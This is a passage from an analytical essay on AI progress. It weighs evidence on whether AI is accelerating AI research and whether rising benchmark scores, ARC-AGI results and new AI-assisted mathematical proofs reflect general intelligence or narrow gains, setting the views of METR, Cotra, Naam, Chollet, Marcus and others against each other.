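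METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but thinks other factors probably mattered more when the speed-up began in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. The AI Futures Project used that figure when it moved its forecasts earlier. In the interviews, one researcher said that trying an idea used to take a day or two of coding, and that AI made it worth testing more ideas. Another sometimes gives an agent ten ideas at once.

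Outsiders can check little of this beyond the index. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the evidence behind METR's conclusion about compute. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

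Even if the figure of 1.9 were confirmed, we still wouldn't know whether the feedback sustains itself, because METR compared the average pace in two periods. A one-off improvement in research tools could produce the same two averages, and progress would then continue at the new, faster pace. If r is above 1, however, the pace itself keeps rising. One year of data can hardly distinguish these two cases, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that we can't work out from the basic growth equation how soon an observer could distinguish them.

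### Cotra's inference

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. The argument is that capability depends on training compute as well as algorithms, and compute is growing no faster than before. If compute normally supplies 40% of progress and algorithms 60%, then doubling the total requires algorithms to supply 160% of the normal total, which is 2.7 times their usual contribution. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

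Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the labour needed further. Cotra therefore puts today's multiplier on labour at perhaps ten, as if each researcher could do ten days of work in one.

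| Step | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's index rises faster | 1.9 times | Measurement, mostly on checkable tests |
| AI causes most of the current speed-up | about 80% | METR's guess, based largely on redacted evidence |
| Algorithms improve faster | 2–3 times | Calculation from an assumed role for compute |
| AI multiplies researchers' labour | 4–9 times | Calculation that gives labour and experiments equal weight |
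| Labour also makes up for harder ideas | about 10 times | Rough adjustment |
| The speed-up compounds | superintelligence within a year | Extrapolation, which Cotra calls naive |

Small changes in the early steps of this calculation greatly change the result. If the index rose only 1.4 times as fast, as METR estimates when it includes all developers' models, the same 40–60 split would imply that algorithms improved 1.7 times as fast and that labour was multiplied by less than three. Weighting labour and experiments equally matters as much. With equal weights, algorithms that improve 2.5 times as fast imply about six times the labour, but they imply less than four times if labour has a weight of 0.7 and more than twenty times if it has a weight of 0.3.

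Cotra points out that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, close to the calculated ten. Other estimates are lower or less specific. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming that the code was as good as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though others at METR disagree. In METR's May survey (2026), the median estimate of the increase in the value of respondents' work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question, and the median for speed was three times. Faster work is not always more valuable, and people may misjudge both speed and value. None of these sources directly measures a tenfold gain.

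### Naam's case against an intelligence explosion

Naam accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress. But in September he argued that this feedback loop would not lead to a runaway. Naam (2026) writes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that, on the best current data, the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress. On one simple reading of Naam's figure, each gain in capability leads to a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large, and so on, for a total of 1.11 to 1.25 times the original gain. On that reading, forecasters should expect somewhat faster progress, but much slower than in the accelerating case in the table above.

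Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises Naam's reasons for doubting that AI research done by AI will speed up progress. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of research. Each improvement in AI should speed up research by less than the one before, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

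METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is evidence against the claim that progress was not accelerating, but the other reasons do not depend on that claim. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose analysis Smith also describes, agree that progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. Progress can still speed up if spending grows fast enough, so a faster trend does not prove that the feedback loop is strong.

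Naam agrees with Chan and colleagues more about the present than about the future. Both think that automation has not yet made AI researchers productive enough to trigger an explosion, but Chan and colleagues believe that newer systems are probably approaching that point. Their tenfold acceleration assumes that AI does all the research and that nothing else holds it back, and Naam objects to both assumptions. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

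### Why a faster index is weak evidence about general ability

Most of the tests in AECI have clear goals and verifiable results. Its rise is therefore good evidence that Anthropic's models are improving faster on checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence that they are improving faster at everything else, which premise 3 of the trend argument would require.

An index built mainly from checkable tests can rise faster even when progress on open-ended tasks has not sped up. Suppose an index gives 90% of its weight to checkable tasks and 10% to open-ended ones. In the first year, ability on checkable tasks rises by 15 points and ability on open-ended tasks by 10, so the index rises by 14.5. In the next year, checkable ability rises by 30 points and open-ended ability again by 10, so the index rises by 28, about 1.9 times as much. The same 1.9 could also appear if both kinds of ability had sped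 up, so the index alone can't distinguish the two cases. AECI does not combine its tests by simple averaging, but any single score built mainly from checkable tests has this weakness.

Research feedback makes the problem worse, because AI systems doing research can improve AI fastest where a machine can score the results. An agent can try hundreds of changes to a training method, test each one and keep those that work. Testing a model that plans clinical trials takes months and involves patients. Proponents of the narrow view should therefore expect feedback to raise benchmark scores faster, as proponents of the general view do.

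Ord argues that a model with an infinite time horizon would do the kinds of task in METR's suite with perfect reliability, but might still lack abilities that the suite doesn't test, such as creativity or learning continually from experience. Unlimited computing power might not help either in fields where nobody has a clear way to score the output.

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster whose argument Smith quotes, thinks narrow gains could still matter because AI research resembles mathematics. Both reward persistence and the ability to connect known ideas, and both produce results that can be checked. If he is right, models that are good only at checkable work could still automate AI research, then search for ways to train models on open-ended tasks. That search would need some way to recognise progress on those tasks, which current training methods lack.

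## The case that general intelligence is scaling

If recent success reflects a broad ability that grows with scale, as the general view holds, then training on code and mathematics should also make a model better at work that nobody knows how to score. The shortage of tasks that a machine can score would then matter less, because a rising index of checkable tasks would be a fair guide to progress on everything else, as premise 3 of the trend argument requires.

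### Three meanings of generality

Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 kinds of office task until it does 900 of them as well as an experienced employee. The model has *breadth*, because it does many different tasks well. If a customer then asks for a task outside the 1,000, how well the model does on its first attempt depends on *transfer*, which is how far its training helps with unfamiliar tasks. Its *speed of learning* depends on how much practice and correction it needs before it does the new task well.

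A system can have breadth, transfer or fast learning without the other two. A twelve-year-old has far less breadth than a current AI model but can pick up a new card game in ten minutes. A company with enough money could give a model great breadth by training it on every task separately, with no transfer. Arguments that general intelligence is scaling often use evidence of breadth to support claims about transfer or learning.

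### Simple methods and computing power

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, makes the best-known historical argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. The chess program that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

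Sutton argues that researchers plan as if computing power were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge gives the quickest improvement. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, much more computing power becomes available, and the hand-built parts make the extra power harder to use. This suggests that developers can build a language model that is good at law and chemistry without having a theory of either.

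In Sutton's argument, "general" describes the method, not the system it produces. Search and learning succeeded at chess, Go and speech recognition, but the program that mastered Go could only play Go. People with the narrow view can accept all of Sutton's history, since they also expect computing power to produce results wherever developers have a clear measure of success. Sutton also wanted agents that can discover as people do, rather than agents that contain what people have already discovered. Models that start by learning from human text only partly fit that description.

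### One factor behind the scores

Language models offer better evidence, because the same model is scored on many different tests. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, so models that do well on one usually do well on another. The correlation was almost as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for benchmarks from the same category (0.79).

Researchers summarise such correlations with methods from the study of human intelligence. They put all the benchmarks on a common scale, calculate the correlation between each pair, and find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from model to model. This sum is called the first principal component. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, it accounts for this share of the total variation:

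**share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K**

With twelve benchmarks, the first component accounts for 8% of the variation in scores if the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 81% if they correlate at 0.79. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found nearly the same share, 79%, in a sample of 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) whose scores on twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79. A large share is therefore mostly a restatement of the fact that the benchmarks correlate.

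Several other recent studies also find a dominant factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed models released up to 2025. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 19 language and reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as Zhu did. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed the data behind Epoch's capability index. Some of the figures below refer to shared variation, which excludes variation specific to a single benchmark.

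| Study | Data | Share of the largest factor | After allowing for date or size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | 77% (date) |
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79%, or 75% of shared variation | 60% of shared variation (date) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | – |
| Kearns | 19 tasks | 72% of shared variation | average correlation falls from 0.64 to 0.48 (size) |
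| Epoch AI | benchmarks from 2023 onward | about 50% | – |

In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. The comparison makes AI look better than it should, though. If we test children aged 4 to 16 on vocabulary, long division and the long jump, their scores will correlate strongly because older children do better at everything, but practising the long jump doesn't improve their long division. AI models differ in a similar way, since newer ones usually have more computing power, data and money behind them.

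The last column shows that the common factor shrinks but remains large when researchers try to remove this effect. Zhu's estimate of the reduction is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from minus 5 to 33 percentage points. The correction can also remove too much or too little. It removes real progress along with the passage of time, as Zhu points out. But it leaves in place other reasons for scores to rise together, such as the overlapping internet text that most models learn from and developers' focus on the same well-known benchmarks.

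Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three or eight factors. When Kearns rescaled the scores to account for the tests' floors and ceilings, the dominant factor split into two of similar size. A comparable rescaling of Zhu's data made the single factor even more dominant.

Krakauer argues that the common factor has been weakening as developers specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months, but these samples are tiny. Zhu's data come from July 2026, well after reasoning models arrived, and still support only one factor, although the benchmarks are different.

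Zhu's most useful result for premise 3 concerns four benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service. If such work drew on a separate ability, these four should have formed their own factor, but by the rule Zhu fixed in advance, they did not. Zhu also predicted models' scores on each of the four. A model's release date and size explained 46% of the variation, and its average score on the other eleven benchmarks explained 77%. So scores on academic and work-like tests go together. But the eleven always included the other three work benchmarks, and Zhu did not try leaving out all four at once.

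### The same trend in other fields

A single growing ability should also produce progress in fields where AI is still weak. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked for this by estimating time horizons from published results on nine benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. Self-driving horizons doubled much more slowly, about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

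Closing a 50-fold gap takes 5.6 doublings, or a little under two years at one doubling every four months. That agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. At the rate self-driving improves, closing the same gap would take more than nine years. If AGI requires even one ability that improves that slowly, a trend line for software will give a date much too early.

METR acknowledges that these benchmarks cover little of the economy. They mostly leave out the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. People may also tend to publish benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen, which would make exponential growth look more widespread than it is.

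Parallel trends are also weak evidence of transfer. Tesla's software is a separate system trained to drive, so its progress shows that learning works for driving, as Sutton would expect, but not that a model trained on something else would learn to drive. Similar growth rates in several fields could come from one ability improving everywhere or from several budgets growing together.

### New mathematics

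On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. Until then, a sceptic could say that models did well on problems whose answers people already knew. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns a function that encodes the prime numbers. It sets the tightest possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). Alpöge published the proof without an accompanying paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified it the next day (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

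In October 2026, AI also refuted the 3SUM hypothesis, a standard assumption in computer science. The hypothesis was that the time needed to decide whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero must grow roughly as the square of the list's length. The refutation means that some algorithm can do this in time that grows as a lower power of the length.

No model could have found these proofs in its training data, so they are good evidence of transfer within mathematics, from problems people had solved to problems nobody had. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so producing it also took considerable breadth within the field.

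The usual objection is that mathematics is unusually easy to train for because it can be checked. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements illustrates how much this matters. It includes mathematical proofs, faster matrix multiplication, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language, and the discovery of nearly a thousand vulnerabilities in the Linux operating system. A computer can test nearly everything on the list; the main exception is proposals for new uses of existing drugs.

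But a checker can't find a proof. A 100-step proof with ten options at each step has 10^100 possible sequences, far more than any computer could test. A model that finds one must have learned which steps are promising, which we would call judgment in a human mathematician. The objection still applies to how the model acquired that judgment. If it learned from enormous numbers of scored attempts, we should expect equally good judgment in other fields with reliable scoring, but we can't assume it will appear in management or diplomacy.

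How much people helped also matters. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine article contrasting Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release of 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. The 377 results are better evidence of what models can do without help, though the Riemann proof better shows how deep AI-assisted work can go.

### The argument that AGI is already here

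In a 2026 Comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, argue that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. This is a bolder claim than most people with the general view make. According to Johnson's account of the essay for the university, they define general intelligence as breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with strong performance in each. They do not require perfection, mastery of every task or a humanlike mind, because no person is perfect or can do everything, and the human brain is only one possible design.

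Chen and his colleagues then judge models by the kind of evidence we use for people, in increasingly demanding tiers. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people ever achieve. Chen and his colleagues think leading models meet all but the highest tier, and the mathematical results of autumn 2026 arguably reach that tier in one field. They argue that if we accept this evidence of general intelligence in people, we should also accept it in models.

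They answer several objections by comparing models with people. Models confidently state falsehoods, but people have false memories and biases. Models lack bodies, but Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody thought him less intelligent for it. Another objection is that models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems, but the new proofs are strong evidence against this.

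The assumption that an achievement is equally good evidence of general ability in a person and in a model is harder to defend. We know from long experience that people who can win an olympiad medal can almost certainly learn other things, such as how to run a shop. We have no comparable experience of models, so a model's medal may be much weaker evidence of what else it can do. Treating the two alike assumes that ability transfers across tasks in models, which is what proponents of the general view need to show.

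Defining intelligence by breadth and depth also leaves out the speed of learning. According to Johnson, the four describe the demand for "instant learning" as one of several standards that industry sets for profit and that we don't apply to individual people. Nobody learns instantly, but most people can learn a new job in weeks or months from a little instruction. A system that could never learn anything after its training could still meet a standard of breadth and depth. The AI researcher François Chollet has long objected to such standards because, he argues, developers can produce skill with enough training data.

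### What the general view predicts

Epoch AI's essay on the common factor describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Existing benchmark scores would look about the same in both worlds.

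The difference should appear in tasks that models weren't trained on. In the deep world, a model trained to be better at mathematics would also get better at, say, settling a dispute between neighbours. Current models would rank in roughly the same order on a new test of some unusual skill as they do on older tests, and larger models would need fewer examples to learn each new skill. In the contingent world, training on one skill would barely improve others, the models would rank in a very different order on the new test, and each new skill would take about as much effort to add as the last.

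Epoch proposes a version of the ranking test. To avoid the problem of comparing children of different ages, researchers should compare models released at about the same time. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. Tests that leading models do badly on also get the most attention, which could make the contingent world look more likely than it is.

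After removing the common factor from its data, Epoch found a second, much weaker one that was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at working as agents but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Epoch took this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on coding agents without also getting exceptional mathematical ability. About a year later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's mathematical ability may have grown out of its coding ability after all, or Anthropic may have since trained it for mathematics.

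Premise 3 could hold even in the contingent world, as long as developers kept improving every important ability at a similar pace. Epoch expects capabilities to keep rising quite generally while investment allows it. If money ran short, developers would probably neglect the least profitable abilities first, and an index built from the others would stop tracking general ability, so premises 2 and 3 would tend to fail together. This makes the trend argument as a whole a little stronger. If each premise has an 80% chance and premises 2 and 3 are always true or false together, the chance that all four hold rises from the earlier 41% to 51%.

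## The case that the gains are narrow

Sceptics who think the gains are narrow can accept every benchmark score and every new proof and still deny that general ability is growing. They say that scores rise together because developers work on raising all of them at once, and that the proofs came from heavy training on tasks whose results can be checked. They have several separate arguments for this view, and a result that refutes one often doesn't affect the others.

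### The first-step fallacy

The oldest argument is against the idea that narrow successes lie on a path to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that researchers have been advancing along a single path to AI since their first programs, so even a trivial gain brings them closer. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes both brothers and lists this belief first among four fallacies behind overconfident forecasts. People had described the chess computer Deep Blue, the quiz program Watson and the language model GPT-3 as first steps of this kind.

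The comparison shows that a measure can rise steadily without leading to the target, which is a fair objection to premise 3. But we know that climbing trees doesn't lead to spaceflight because we know how rockets work. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, as Mitchell stresses, so nobody can say whether the current gains in AI lead to AGI.

Mitchell's history also supports both sides. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk, see and write. In 1960 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Funding collapsed after such promises failed. Yet the perceptron was a first step towards the networks that now talk, see and write, which descend from it but took six more decades to develop. This record is good evidence that researchers misjudge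 how far they have to go, but weaker evidence that they are on the wrong path.

Another fallacy Mitchell describes is assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines. Walking down a crowded pavement takes us no conscious effort, but only because the difficult skills it requires evolved long ago. If she is right, AI's success at problems that defeat human experts is weak evidence that it can do what most people find easy. Some of her examples have dated, such as conversational companions, which she listed in 2021 among the technologies that had proved much harder than expected.

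### Two systems with equal skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Skill alone is a poor sign of it, he argues, because developers can "buy" skill by building in knowledge of a task or by adding training data. Simplified, his measure is:

**intelligence = average over many tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)**

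Generalisation difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the system and its developers have already encountered. Suppose two programs both win 70% of their games at a new card game. Both started with the same knowledge, but the first played a million practice games and the second played 50. They are equally skilled, but the second is far more intelligent by this definition. If the rules changed, we would expect the second program to adapt much sooner.

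Chollet's extreme case is a program that stores situations in a table with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data it could master any video game without getting any better at generalising. OpenAI Five learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play and beat top human players, but it could only play a version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, weaker players had found ways to beat it reliably.

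A chess title or an olympiad medal is better evidence of general ability in a person than in a program, because a person has to learn the skill, while a program can be built with it. Chollet uses this point to answer the complaint that sceptics move the goalposts whenever AI succeeds at something. By his definition of intelligence, no single skill was ever the goal. His answer is consistent, but it means high scores on familiar kinds of task can never prove him wrong. He designed a test of learning because only that kind of test could refute him.

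### The three versions of ARC-AGI

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and the harder ARC-AGI-2 (2025) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle and need only basic ideas, such as counting. ARC-AGI-3 (2026) replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so players must discover the controls and the goal. It measures whether players succeed and how few actions they need. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them.

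On ARC-AGI-1, scores rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet said that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in spring 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's public leaderboard, *Results*.

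| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 (September) | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

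All three versions are now close to solved, which is strong evidence against the view that language models cannot handle unfamiliar tasks. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he predicted, and he moved his AGI forecast earlier.

The two smaller models give the narrow view some support. Inkling 2 Small solves most of the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 but makes almost no progress in the games, so its skill at one kind of novel puzzle did not carry over to another. GPT-6 Astra is a less clear case. Pixel Magazine reports that it topped Epoch's index but scored 61 on an index from the tester Artificial Analysis, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can apparently make an enormous gain on ARC-AGI-3 without improving on another broad set of tests.

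The gain is also disputed because it depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scores 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features. The standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes, while the other also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Constantin's (2026) *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* credits the software for the result. That goes too far, because the features are general tools for managing memory and do not explain the games to the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that all customers can use. Even the 62.7% score was twice the best on the leaderboard in July.

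How efficiently Astra learned matters more under Chollet's definition. With OpenAI's harness, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. But the count excludes any practice before the game starts. If OpenAI had trained Astra on thousands of similar games, that practice would belong under "experience" in Chollet's formula and make the result much less impressive. Outsiders don't know whether it did. Chollet warned in February that scores would rise quickly if large companies targeted the test.

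*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more broadly that Chollet's definition may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize partly agrees. Its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

### Whether models remember or reason

A related argument starts from Chollet's 2019 view that deep learning models, like his lookup table, could reach any level of skill if their training examples densely covered the situations they would face. Applied to current models, this view predicts strong performance where text is plentiful or a machine can score unlimited practice attempts, and weaker performance elsewhere. Mowshowitz (2026) describes something like this pattern in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finding that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but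 struggles to work out what the user wanted.

Researchers can test for simple memorisation by altering familiar questions. *GSM-Symbolic*, a 2024 study by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, did this with a popular set of school mathematics problems. Changing only the names and numbers usually lowered scores a little, but adding an irrelevant remark lowered them much more. One problem about picking kiwis mentioned that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total. Such remarks lowered the worst-affected model's score by about 65 percentage points, but lowered the score of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, by only about 18.

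If the models had memorised answers, changing the numbers should have lowered their scores sharply. The results suggest that they had learned procedures but often applied them without checking which information was relevant. Current models have produced new mathematical proofs, which rules out pure memorisation. But the proofs don't refute the coverage argument, because the models may still rely on having trained on many similar problems.

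Another Apple study, from 2025, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, moving a stack of n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 127 moves for seven discs and 1,023 for ten. The models solved small stacks and failed completely on larger ones, even when the researchers gave them the method. The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM), took this as evidence that such models cannot reason reliably beyond what they were trained on.

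Critics replied that the researchers had required the models to write out every move. Fifteen discs take 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write, but a model could write a short program that solves the puzzle at any size. Current models routinely solve problems this way. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, the model wrote its own search programs and planners for games it had not seen before. The 2025 failure is therefore weak evidence of what models can do with ordinary tools.

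### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

If reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable at what they could already do, the rapid progress since 2024 may have a limit set by pre-training. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They gave models many attempts at each problem, both before and after reinforcement learning, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then:

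**chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

The trained models did better with one attempt. With many attempts, often hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 2% | 60% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 1% | 0% |
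| Average, one attempt | 1.5% | 30% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Training made the model far more useful, but the model also stopped finding a rare solution to problem B. Yue and colleagues concluded that current methods mainly make models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce.

Two replies followed that year. Xumeng Wen and colleagues pointed out that a base model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, especially when given hundreds of attempts. When they required correct reasoning as well as a correct answer, the trained models stayed ahead. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks, and it solved some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt.

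The distinction between adding an ability and sharpening one also breaks down on long tasks. Suppose a proof needs 100 correct steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. Its chance of completing the proof is 0.5^100, or about 1 in 10^30, so no realistic number of attempts would produce a full proof. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, the chance becomes 37%, so improving steps the model could already do puts the whole proof within reach. Yue's result may therefore be correct for short problems without usefully limiting what training can achieve on tasks that take people a week.

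Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on the leading companies' newest models, because the companies do not release the base versions. The finding also does not show how well the sharpened skills transfer to tasks outside the training, which matters more for premise 3.

### What LeCun and Marcus think is missing

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus argue that language models lack something that more training of the same kind will not supply. In talks from 2023 onward, LeCun argued that errors build up as a model writes one token at a time. If each token has an independent chance e of going fatally wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

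**(1 − e)^n**

With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. But the formula assumes that a model cannot correct its mistakes. Reasoning models often correct theirs, and agents can run tests on their work. Models that finish week-long tasks are strong evidence against this argument.

LeCun's argument about data is harder to dismiss. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes through the eyes, about as much data as the largest language models get from text. He concludes that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and he left Meta to build systems that learn to predict that world. His argument is a good reason to expect slower progress in robotics, but there is less reason to expect it in mathematics, programming or office work, which people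 already do largely through text and symbols.

Marcus wants systems that combine neural networks with symbolic AI, in which programs handle explicit rules and objects. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he told an audience in December 2025 that language models lack world models, which are internal representations of how things work. In Antithesis' 2026 interview, *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, he argued that language models will not reach AGI without symbolic methods, which he thinks companies have quietly begun to adopt.

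While playing ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", but says the key question is how robust the ability is. If Astra learned to do this through ordinary training, Marcus was right that world models matter but wrong that neural networks cannot build them without a separate symbolic component. If OpenAI added such a component, he was right on both points. Either way, developers have at least begun to supply the world models he said were missing, so that gap is now a weaker reason to expect AGI late.

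Scott Alexander questions Marcus's standard. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he argues that people don't have tidy world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate them when they work well. He asked a five-year-old the questions Marcus had used on GPT, and the child did only a little better than GPT. If he is right, strange mistakes show that a system's world model is poor, but not that it has none.

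*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six gaps (hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability) and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is no longer believable for planning or generalisation, given week-long software tasks and the ARC-AGI-3 results. Continual learning is a better candidate for a real gap. Astra can learn the rules of a game while playing it, but that is different from a model that keeps improving at a job for months without its developers retraining it.

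### Bender and Gebru on the word "AI"

The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru question whether AI is a single thing whose progress can be extrapolated. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Protein-folding programs, chess engines and translation software are separate systems built for separate purposes. Grouping them creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly.

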